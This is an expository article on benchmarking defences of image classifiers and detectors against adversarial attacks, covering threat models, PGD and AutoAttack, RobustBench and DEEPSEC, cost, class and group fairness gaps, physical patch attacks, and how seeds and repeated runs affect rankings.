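# Benchmarking adversarial defences on robust accuracy, cost, fairness and physical-world attacks

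## What a benchmark of adversarial defences measures

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model correct when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied these attacks mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A benchmark of adversarial defences runs several defended models through the same attacks and usually compares only their accuracy under attack. That figure does not measure a defence's cost, which classes or people it protects less, or whether it still works when the attacker uses printed paper or worn objects instead of image files.

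### One classifier and one altered image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier might be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and automobile. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If it correctly labels a photograph "cat", an attacker could raise some of the numbers and lower others, none by more than 8, so that its answer becomes "dog". A person comparing the two pictures would still see the same cat.

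A benchmark has to limit what the attacker can do, since otherwise the attacker could paste in a photograph of a dog and the test would be meaningless. The threat model defines these limits. Dong, Fu and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, they have to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model trained on similar data.

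The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the threat model allows. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest shift in any single colour value, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, the limit in the example above. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts, and the usual budget is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift every colour value in the picture by about 2 steps out of 255, or a single value by about 127.

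Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a set Δ of allowed changes δ,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \,\right]$$

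where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. One successful change is enough to lose the image. Making no change at all is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models tested at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, so it classifies about 9,360 of the 10,000 test images correctly before the attack and 7,528 after it. Papers on attacks often report the same result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 19.6% here. Dividing by all 10,000 images would give 18.3%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret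 a success rate.

### Why a test gives only a bound

Nobody can check every allowed change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, the image can have as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions, a count with 3,780 digits. There are more efficient methods than enumeration, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, that the exact calculation for ℓp budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves all such cases in a practical amount of time.

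Evaluators therefore search for a change that fools the model, most commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the model's error, which shows how a small shift in each number would raise or lower that error. It moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any number that has left the allowed range, and repeats, typically for ten to fifty rounds. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one large step.

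The most widely used defence, adversarial training, also relies on PGD. The developer runs an attack on each batch of training images using the current model, then adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps per batch takes about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training.

An attack that finds a harmful change proves that the model fails on that image. An attack that finds nothing proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate works from the opposite side: it is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on a given image. Some images may be safe although the proof method cannot show it, so the share of images with a correct answer and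 a certificate is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on robust accuracy because, they argue, certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models not trained for certification.

A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, and can exaggerate some defences' robustness far more than others'. Dong and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and a model called ADP, which combines several networks trained to make different errors. Under one-step FGSM at 8/255, both models were 56.0% accurate, so a benchmark that used only FGSM would have rated them equal. Under a many-step attack closely related to PGD, accuracy was 48.3% for the adversarially trained model and 12.2% for ADP.

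The bound can also drop a long way after publication. Croce and colleagues re-examined one model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is the usual test, lowered that figure to 18.50%. Running one of those four attacks with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%, which is still only an upper bound.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) documented defences that did well against the attacks in their original papers but remained highly vulnerable to others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) stated that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. One recurring cause of these failures is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients vanish or turn random, so PGD has no direction to follow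 even though adversarial examples still exist. Evaluators usually address this with an adaptive attack, which they design or tune using knowledge of the particular defence.

### Four questions about a defence

A company buying a defence, or a regulator checking one, would ask how often it works, what it costs, whom it protects less well, and whether it withstands attacks that use physical objects. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act introduces strict robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which gives regulators a legal reason to ask these questions.

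A defence can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested defences for systems that locate pedestrians in images. The attacks were adversarial patches, patterns that can completely change a small area of an image. They measured performance by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. Undefended detectors averaged 30.74 under attack. A defence called PAD raised the average to 76.12, close to the 76.53 of the best defence tested. But PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. When the researchers filmed printed patches, many other defences outperformed PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches.

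The cost of a defence has two parts, lost clean accuracy and overhead. Across the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, Bunzel puts the average loss of clean accuracy at 7.59 percentage points against an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture. Overhead is the extra time, memory, energy or money that a model needs when the defence is added. It may arise during training, as with PGD, or on every use, as with PAD.

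A benchmark has to report computation alongside robustness, because a small gain in one may require a large sacrifice in the other. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods. PGD adversarial training with averaged weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack after 7,027 seconds of training, while a faster method called LIET reached 49.99% after 2,605 seconds. Neither method is better on both measures. A defence is Pareto-optimal when no other tested defence is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A benchmark with several measures will usually have a handful of Pareto-optimal defences and no single winner.

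Average robust accuracy doesn't show whether a defence protects all classes or groups equally. A ten-class model with 70% robust accuracy might average about 73% on nine classes and 40% on the tenth. This difference in robust accuracy between output classes is the class gap. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed certified scores for each class and found "cat" the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 models they examined. A group gap is the difference in a stated error or decision rate between groups of people, such as the rate at which a face-recognition system rejects genuine users of different ages. Measuring it requires test data that record which groups people belong to, and CIFAR-10 has no such data.

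### Physical transfer and model transfer

An attack computed on an image file may stop working once the image is printed and photographed. Physical transfer is how well an attack computed on digital inputs still works after someone has printed, worn or displayed it and a sensor has captured it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested this with clean and adversarial images that were printed on an office printer, photographed with a phone under normal indoor light, cropped automatically and fed back to the classifier. It then computed a destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier after this process.

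Digital results predict physical ones poorly. In a test with six images, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks, so the classifier recovered the right labels. Versions of the same attacks that accounted for the printer and camera drove accuracy to zero in many cases, but did poorly as image files. A defence that passes a digital test may therefore still fail against attacks designed for the camera. Six images are too few to show how general this pattern is.

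Model transfer, by contrast, involves no printing. It is the extent to which an attack computed on one model also works on another, and it matters for attackers who cannot see inside their target. Dong and colleagues found that an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 70.3% accuracy against many-step adversarial examples made on a different model, but 0.0% when they ran the same attack on the network directly. An evaluator who tests a defence only with examples made on other models is therefore using a weak attack.

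Transfer to the physical world and transfer to other models can fail independently, so a careful experiment tests them in combination. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports success rates for 100 adversarial images before and after each was printed and photographed from 10 centimetres, both on the models used to build the attacks and on other models. Patch attacks that succeeded on the models used to build them had low success rates on most of the others.

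### What the existing suites measure

Most suites cover one or two of the four questions. The RobustBench leaderboard lists clean and robust accuracy for each model. In the accompanying paper, Croce and colleagues also analyse robust accuracy by class, but they leave adversarial patches to future work. A broader study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), scored 326 image models on nine qualities, including robustness to FGSM and PGD, balance between classes, and number of parameters. However, it measures class balance on unaltered images, and a parameter count does not reflect the cost of adversarial training, which normally leaves the size of the network unchanged.

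| Suite | Accuracy under attack | Cost of the defence | Class or group gap | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench (Croce and colleagues) | Yes | Clean accuracy | By class, in the paper | None found |
| VanillaBench (Bunzel) | Yes, from RobustBench | Clean accuracy lost against undefended models | None found | None found |
| FastAT Benchmark (Pan and Yao) | Yes | Clean accuracy, training time, peak memory | None found | None found |
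| GF-Score (Shah and colleagues) | Certified scores instead | None found | By class | None found |
| Beyond Accuracy (Hesse and colleagues) | Yes | Clean accuracy, parameter count | By class, unaltered images only | None found |
| Patch-defence benchmark (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes, as average precision | Time per image | None found | Printed patches |

Work on physical attacks started later and has mostly relied on substitutes for real objects. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) stated that no benchmark for physical attacks existed. One reason it gave was that print quality and materials differ between laboratories, which makes results hard to reproduce. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *PADetBench* by running 23 physical attacks against 48 object detectors in simulation. Armory, a testbed from a programme of the US defence research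 agency DARPA, includes a scenario that renders patches into video roughly as they would look if printed. The same programme produced APRICOT, which DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes as a dataset for studying physical patch attacks on object detectors.

Benchmarks compare groups of people even less often. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) assessed both robustness to attack and fairness across groups defined by attributes such as race and gender, with a view to decisions in finance, healthcare and criminal justice. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for face recognition, distinguishes digital attacks from wearable ones, such as a patterned spectacle frame. Face recognition is an obvious place to measure physical attacks and differences between groups together.

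A search found no suite that measures all four on the same defended models. The patch-defence benchmark comes closest, measuring all but fairness. Its detection scores cover only one class, "person", so they cannot show gaps between classes. Detection could still be compared across pedestrians of different ages or skin tones, but the benchmark's main text does not do this. Its physical test is also small, with 540 frames from one phone. A buyer cannot get all four measurements by combining rows of the table, because the class gaps in GF-Score are for image classifiers, while the printed-patch results are for pedestrian detectors with different defences.

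## Setting the task, the threat model and the rules of comparison

Measuring robustness, cost, fairness and physical attacks on the same defended models requires a task that supports all four measurements. CIFAR-10, the best-studied option, supports only some of them. Evaluators can compare almost a hundred public defended models on it and measure accuracy gaps between its classes. But it has no data on groups of people, and the objects in its pictures are not available for an attacker to alter and photograph again.

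### Choosing a task

Using traffic signs would let the benchmark include physical attacks, since an attacker can put stickers on a real sign. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign also has obvious consequences. But signs don't belong to groups of people, so the benchmark could measure fairness only as gaps between classes of sign.

Records used for tabular decisions, such as loan approvals, often include age and sex, so a benchmark can measure fairness on them, but it can't test physical-world attacks that rely on printed or worn objects. The usual ℓ∞ budget, which sets the same limit for every column, also makes little sense when one column holds income and another holds occupation. An applicant can misstate income more easily than age, so the threat model needs a separate limit for each column.

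A person-detection task lets evaluators test physical attacks that use printed patches and patterned clothing. They can measure gaps between groups of people if someone labels the people in the images by group, and they could also measure gaps between object classes if the task included cyclists and cars. Detectors return boxes instead of a single label, so evaluators would have to adapt attacks written for classifiers.

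Face recognition comes closest to supporting every measurement in this comparison. For example, a door camera that recognises 200 enrolled employees picks one label from a fixed list, so the definition of robust accuracy and the standard attacks used for CIFAR-10 still apply. With the employees' consent, evaluators can record age, sex and skin tone and compare error rates between groups. An attacker can mount a physical attack by printing a patterned spectacle frame and wearing it to the door. Each class is one person with perhaps a few dozen photographs, so comparisons between classes are noisy, but comparisons between groups are less so because each group includes many people.

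| Task | Robust accuracy | Cost | Class gap | Group gap | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Signs and stickers |
| Tabular decisions | Yes, with a limit for each column | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person detection | As average precision | Yes | Only with further classes | If someone labels the people | Patches and clothing |
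| Face recognition | Yes | Yes | Noisy, one person per class | Yes, if groups are on record | Spectacle frames |

Instead of one shared task, a benchmark could use a set of linked tasks, for example CIFAR-10 for robust accuracy and cost, faces for group gaps, and pedestrians for printed patches. Each task could then use an established dataset with plenty of test images. But retraining a defence on a second dataset produces a different model. If the face model had a small group gap and the pedestrian model resisted patches, the results would not show whether any single model does both.

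A shared task is therefore the better basis for a combined result, though it takes more work. RobustBench lists models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so developers would have to retrain their defences on faces. Photographing volunteers is slow, which keeps the physical sample small. A defence that does well on faces may also do badly on traffic signs, so a second task is worth adding once the first is complete. CIFAR-10 remains useful for checking the software. An evaluator can attack a public model and compare the result with the published figure before running the same code on faces.

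### Fixing the threat model: lessons from DEEPSEC

An earlier attempt at a broad comparison shows how much depends on the threat model. In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for running many attacks against many defences, at a leading security conference. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that DEEPSEC's results were fundamentally flawed.

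A perturbation budget should be small enough that the correct label cannot change, but some of DEEPSEC's were too large. On CIFAR-10 it used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and in other tests the budget reached 0.5 and 0.6. With colour values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same solid grey, which no model could classify.

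The results also showed that, on a dataset of handwritten digits, an attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so a properly working attack cannot do worse with the larger budget. Evaluators can look for this warning sign in their own results.

DEEPSEC also tested defences against attacks that the defences' developers had never claimed to stop. PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, for example, is meant for ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 (about 8/255), but DEEPSEC also scored it against attacks that limit the number of changed values instead of the size of each change. Carlini asks evaluators to state explicitly when a test falls outside a defence's stated threat model. This will happen constantly in a benchmark with a physical test, because a printed spectacle frame changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255. The physical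 test is still worth running because buyers need the result, but its score should be reported separately from the digital one, with a note on what the developers claimed.

DEEPSEC's most misleading step was to score each defence by its mean result over all the attacks. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth averages 81%, yet an attacker who knows the tenth attack succeeds every time. The average also mixed threat models. Carlini points out that it corresponds to an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ half of the time), picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, and stops after one attempt. A benchmark should instead count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack within one threat model.

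DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks were misleading because their success rates were calculated over different numbers of images. DEEPSEC tested defences only on adversarial images that had already fooled an undefended model, which left 134 images for a one-step attack called LLC and all 1,000 for its iterative version, ILLC. Against PGD adversarial training, LLC had a 39% success rate and ILLC had 16.3%, so the weaker attack appeared stronger, although LLC succeeded on only about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

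DEEPSEC also contained mistakes in its reimplementations of existing attacks and defences. Its FGSM attack fooled a digit classifier 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Its PGD adversarial training used a smaller network than the original method requires, mixed unaltered images into the training, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicted earlier results. Anyone who reimplements defences for a benchmark runs this risk and should check each one against its developers' code.

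### How RobustBench keeps its scores comparable

Croce and colleagues cite several of these faults as reasons for the design of RobustBench. They fix the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker always has full knowledge of the model. Seven CIFAR-10 entries carry a note that they use a slightly smaller budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

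To join the leaderboard, developers must publish a paper and share the trained model. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, which guards against inflated self-reported scores. If developers report their own AutoAttack result without sharing the model, the maintainers may list it temporarily as "unverified" and can later remove it.

The RobustBench leaderboard reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and ranks models by the latter. On 2 April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16, a very large image network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), ranked first on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% on both attack measures. No entry dated from after 2024, so newer defences that are not listed may have surpassed it.

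The model that Bunzel names as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, ranked second. It is the top-ranked model with an operator called MeanSparse inserted after training. Because MeanSparse makes gradients less useful to an attacker, evaluators ran a PGD-style attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the operator. Accuracy then fell to 73.10%, below that of the model without MeanSparse. The same reversal appears in two other pairs of models, including one on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100.

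| Base model | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Measured by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would have shown a gain of one to two points in each pair. All these accuracies are upper bounds, so a better attack might lower the base models' accuracy too, but there is no longer evidence of a gain. Another entry, a network with a component based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% accuracy under a further attack. It ranks sixteenth but would have ranked fifth by AutoAttack alone. If a benchmark doesn't record later attacks, defences can stay high in its rankings after they have been broken.

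### What the three exclusions buy

RobustBench generally excludes three kinds of defence so that it can use one automatic test for all models. Its maintainers consider tailor-made attacks valuable, but say on the RobustBench site that they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

The first restriction excludes models whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, for example because they round the input values before classifying them. This is an extreme case of gradient masking. Excluding these models keeps the main attacks in AutoAttack working and probably leaves out little of value, because Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied solely on zero gradients.

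Excluding randomised defences, which may give different answers to the same image, is a bigger loss, because randomness can improve robustness and some certificates depend on it. The exclusion does give robust accuracy a single clear definition and avoids noisy gradients in the attacks.

The last restriction excludes defences that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image, for example to adapt to the input. Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or requires a great deal of computation. Excluding these methods avoids badly overestimated scores, but it also removes many of the defences that add computation at every use instead of during training. A study of computational overhead that draws its models only from RobustBench would therefore miss some of the slowest defences in use.

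The RobustBench documentation makes an exception for models with provable guarantees. One such CIFAR-10 entry has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which are 0.4 percentage points apart. No other entry's robust accuracy is known as precisely, but the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

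A benchmark for buyers should include all of these defences, because vendors may offer them. It can note that AutoAttack alone is not enough to evaluate them and withhold a robustness rank until someone has tested them with attacks designed for them. Meanwhile, testers can measure their cost, clean accuracy and accuracy gaps between groups on unaltered images.

### Separating the method from everything around it

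A leaderboard ranks finished models, though readers often take it as a ranking of methods. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has several CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, each trained with a million synthetic images. Their best known robust accuracy is 56.66% with a small network, 60.73% with a medium one and 64.20% with a large one. The choice of network alone changes the result by more than seven points, which exceeds the gap between many competing methods.

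Training data can matter even more. A 2024 paper on a new loss function has one entry at 57.09% without extra images and another at 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images. The two entries also use different networks, but the higher-scoring network is shallower.

The training schedule has a similar effect. Pan and Yao raised the accuracy of PGD adversarial training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% by adding weight averaging, which smooths the network's parameters over the course of training. Researchers who combined weight averaging with a new defence and compared the result with plain PGD could wrongly credit the defence with those six points.

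Pan and Yao designed the FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026, to remove these differences. It has three controls:

1. Every method trains the same network on a given dataset: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close relative on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.
2. Every method follows the same recipe, with 100 passes through the data, batches of 128 images, and the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation.
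3. No method may use real or synthetic images from outside the original training set.

They also set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images before training and use these, rather than the test images, to choose which version of each model to test.

Training every method with the same recipe may suit some methods better than others. NuAT, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images, had the best AutoAttack accuracy of the fast methods on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but came last on CIFAR-100, at 14.41%. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that this kind of penalty, used alone, damages training on harder datasets at a strength that works on CIFAR-10. NuAT might therefore have done better on CIFAR-100 with a different setting. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials on each dataset would be fairer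 than giving them all the same settings.

### The dispute over synthetic images

The ban on outside data is the most contested of the three controls. All ten leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench depend on synthetic images. The top model's developers used 300 million, about 6,000 for every image in the original training set. RobustBench still lists that model as using no extra data, apparently because it counts only real photographs.

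Pan and Yao support their ban with an argument from *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) that enough synthetic images blur the boundary between training and test data. The model has in effect been trained on images very like the test images, so its score may be systematically too high.

One reply is that more data is a legitimate way to gain robustness. A buyer has no reason to care whether a model resists attacks because of its loss function or because of a large training set. If developers fit the image generator only to the training images, it adds no information about the test images beyond what the training images contain. Its pictures resemble the test set because both reflect the same distribution, and the purpose of training is to learn that distribution well. This reply fails if the generator was trained on the test images or close copies of them, so developers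 should disclose its training data.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones. It then trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images plus one group at a time. The most realistic group led to a robust accuracy up to 4% higher than the least realistic. This doesn't resolve the disagreement over synthetic data, because supporters would expect better images to teach the model more, and critics would expect the same result since these images are also likely to be the most similar to the test set.

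Evidence from language models gives the critics some support. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (2026) found that training on synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test questions. The affected models did much worse on mathematics problems with the same structure but a different story. However, the researchers deliberately produced data close to a benchmark, whereas developers of image defences usually try to imitate the training set.

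A fresh test set would be the best way to settle the question for images. Croce and colleagues attacked their models on variants of CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original tended to score higher on the variants too. This suggests that the gains are real, but at the time the highest-ranked model trained on synthetic images had used only a million of them. The correlation could also hold even if all the models that used synthetic data lost a similar amount of accuracy. An experiment is still needed to compare how far accuracy falls on new photographs for models trained with and without synthetic images, using the same network and training recipe.

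A benchmark can have two tracks. A controlled track would fix the network, training recipe, data and number of tuning trials to test which method works better. It should include an undefended network trained in the same way, because Bunzel found an undefended result for the exact architecture for only 90 of 186 robust models. An open track would accept any network and any data to test which available model is the most robust. Developers would have to declare the size of the network, the number of real and synthetic images, the source of the image generator, and the computation used. Entering a method in both tracks would show how much of its open-track score comes from scale.

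### Seeds and repeats

Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the images. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and changing it can change the result greatly. In the FastAT Benchmark, a fast method called ELLE had a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. In that case, no run would be close to the mean, and a paper that reported only one run could have called ELLE either competitive or ineffective, depending on the seed.

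Pan and Yao attribute this kind of spread to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that affects methods trained with one-step attacks. Pan tracked a model trained with FGSM whose accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The model still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the collapse was not visible in the training loop. Before he added a safeguard, Pan's own method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs.

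Three runs can easily miss a failure of this kind. If a method collapses with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing at least one collapse in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a method collapses in half of its runs, three runs have an 87.5% chance of including a collapse, so one such method in eight would look stable. Five runs raise the chance to about 97%. If the method collapses in one run in ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of including a collapse, and evaluators would need 29 runs for a 95% chance. Pan reports a mean of 50.45% over four seeds with his safeguard, and no collapses. A method that collapsed half of the time would still get through four runs one time in sixteen, so a few more seeds would be reassuring.

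Five runs per method is a reasonable minimum for the controlled track, because even PGD adversarial training takes about two hours per run on the small CIFAR-10 network. Evaluators should choose the seeds in advance, publish every run, and report the number of collapsed runs alongside the mean. Dropping a collapsed run as an outlier would hide the risk of collapse, which developers most need to know about.

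Repeats also show which differences are too small to rank. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

In the FastAT results, NuAT leads LIET by 50.10% to 49.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.15. The 0.11-point lead is smaller than the standard error of about 0.13 points, so the two are tied. PGD adversarial training with averaged weights leads LIET by 0.50 points, about four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

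Attacks also start from random points. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two single runs could differ by almost 19 points through chance alone. Evaluators should therefore fix and publish the attack seeds as well, and repeat the attack on at least some models to measure how much its success rate varies.

Such repetition is slow for the largest models. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) puts the time needed to run AutoAttack on the top two CIFAR-10 models at about 114.6 and 177.0 hours. Testing three separately trained copies of the slower one would take 22 days, not counting training. A single trained model is acceptable in the open track, because a buyer receives that particular model and not a random draw from the training method. The score then applies only to the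 weights tested, so developers who want to make a claim about the method need the repeated runs of the controlled track.

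## Measuring robust accuracy with a standard set of attacks

Two research teams can rank the same models in opposite orders if they use different attacks. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark includes an example in its CIFAR-10 results, which compare plain PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) with SSAT, a faster method that trains on one-step attacks. Pan and Yao averaged each result over three seeds.

| Attack | SSAT accuracy | PGD-AT accuracy | Leader |
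|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.40% | 48.35% | SSAT by 4.05 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.70% | 46.74% | SSAT by 4.96 points |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.46% | 46.31% | SSAT by 5.15 points |
| AutoAttack | 38.33% | 44.33% | PGD-AT by 6.00 points |

An evaluation with 50-step PGD would favour SSAT, but one with AutoAttack would favour PGD-AT. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because no figure in the table had a standard deviation above 1.55 points over the three seeds. More PGD steps would not have revealed SSAT's weakness, since going from 10 steps to 50 lowered its accuracy by less than a point, while AutoAttack lowered it by another 13 points.

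All eight figures are upper bounds, so the AutoAttack row is more informative. It shows that SSAT led under PGD because the attack was weak. PGD-AT still isn't proven to be more robust, since a better attack could bring its accuracy below 38.33%. PGD-AT with averaged weights also moves from eighth of the 21 methods under 50-step PGD to first under AutoAttack.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. They proposed it as the minimum test for any defence, not as the strongest possible attack. They began by fixing two weaknesses of PGD: its fixed step size and its usual loss function.

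Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve them. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After halving, it restarts from the best altered image found so far. The early steps therefore explore the whole allowed range, and the later ones refine the most promising result.

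The loss is the quantity the attack tries to increase. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Models compute these probabilities from raw scores called logits. Suppose a three-class model gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 5 for "deer". The probability of "cat" is then about 88%, and the attack can use the gradient to lower it. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the model still classifies every image the same way. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which is a form of gradient masking.

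Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement of robust accuracy.

They therefore introduced a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z is the list of logits, y is the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits,

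$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

For the cat photograph, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is also −0.4, so rescaling no longer affects the attack. The loss becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong answer.

AutoAttack combines APGD with two existing attacks that search in different ways:

1. APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong answer.
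2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss makes nine runs, each of which tries to turn the answer into a different wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB also tries nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It may query the model up to 5,000 times per image. Because it uses only the model's outputs, it can succeed when gradient masking defeats the other three attacks.

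Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 199 wrong names for a door camera that recognises 200 employees. A face-recognition benchmark should therefore try more targets on a sample of images and check whether accuracy falls further.

The four attacks run in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the model still classifies correctly. A robust model therefore takes longer to test than a weak one. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, AutoAttack averaged 5,810 forward passes per image for a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under attack, and 3,351 for a CIFAR-100 model with 42.67%.

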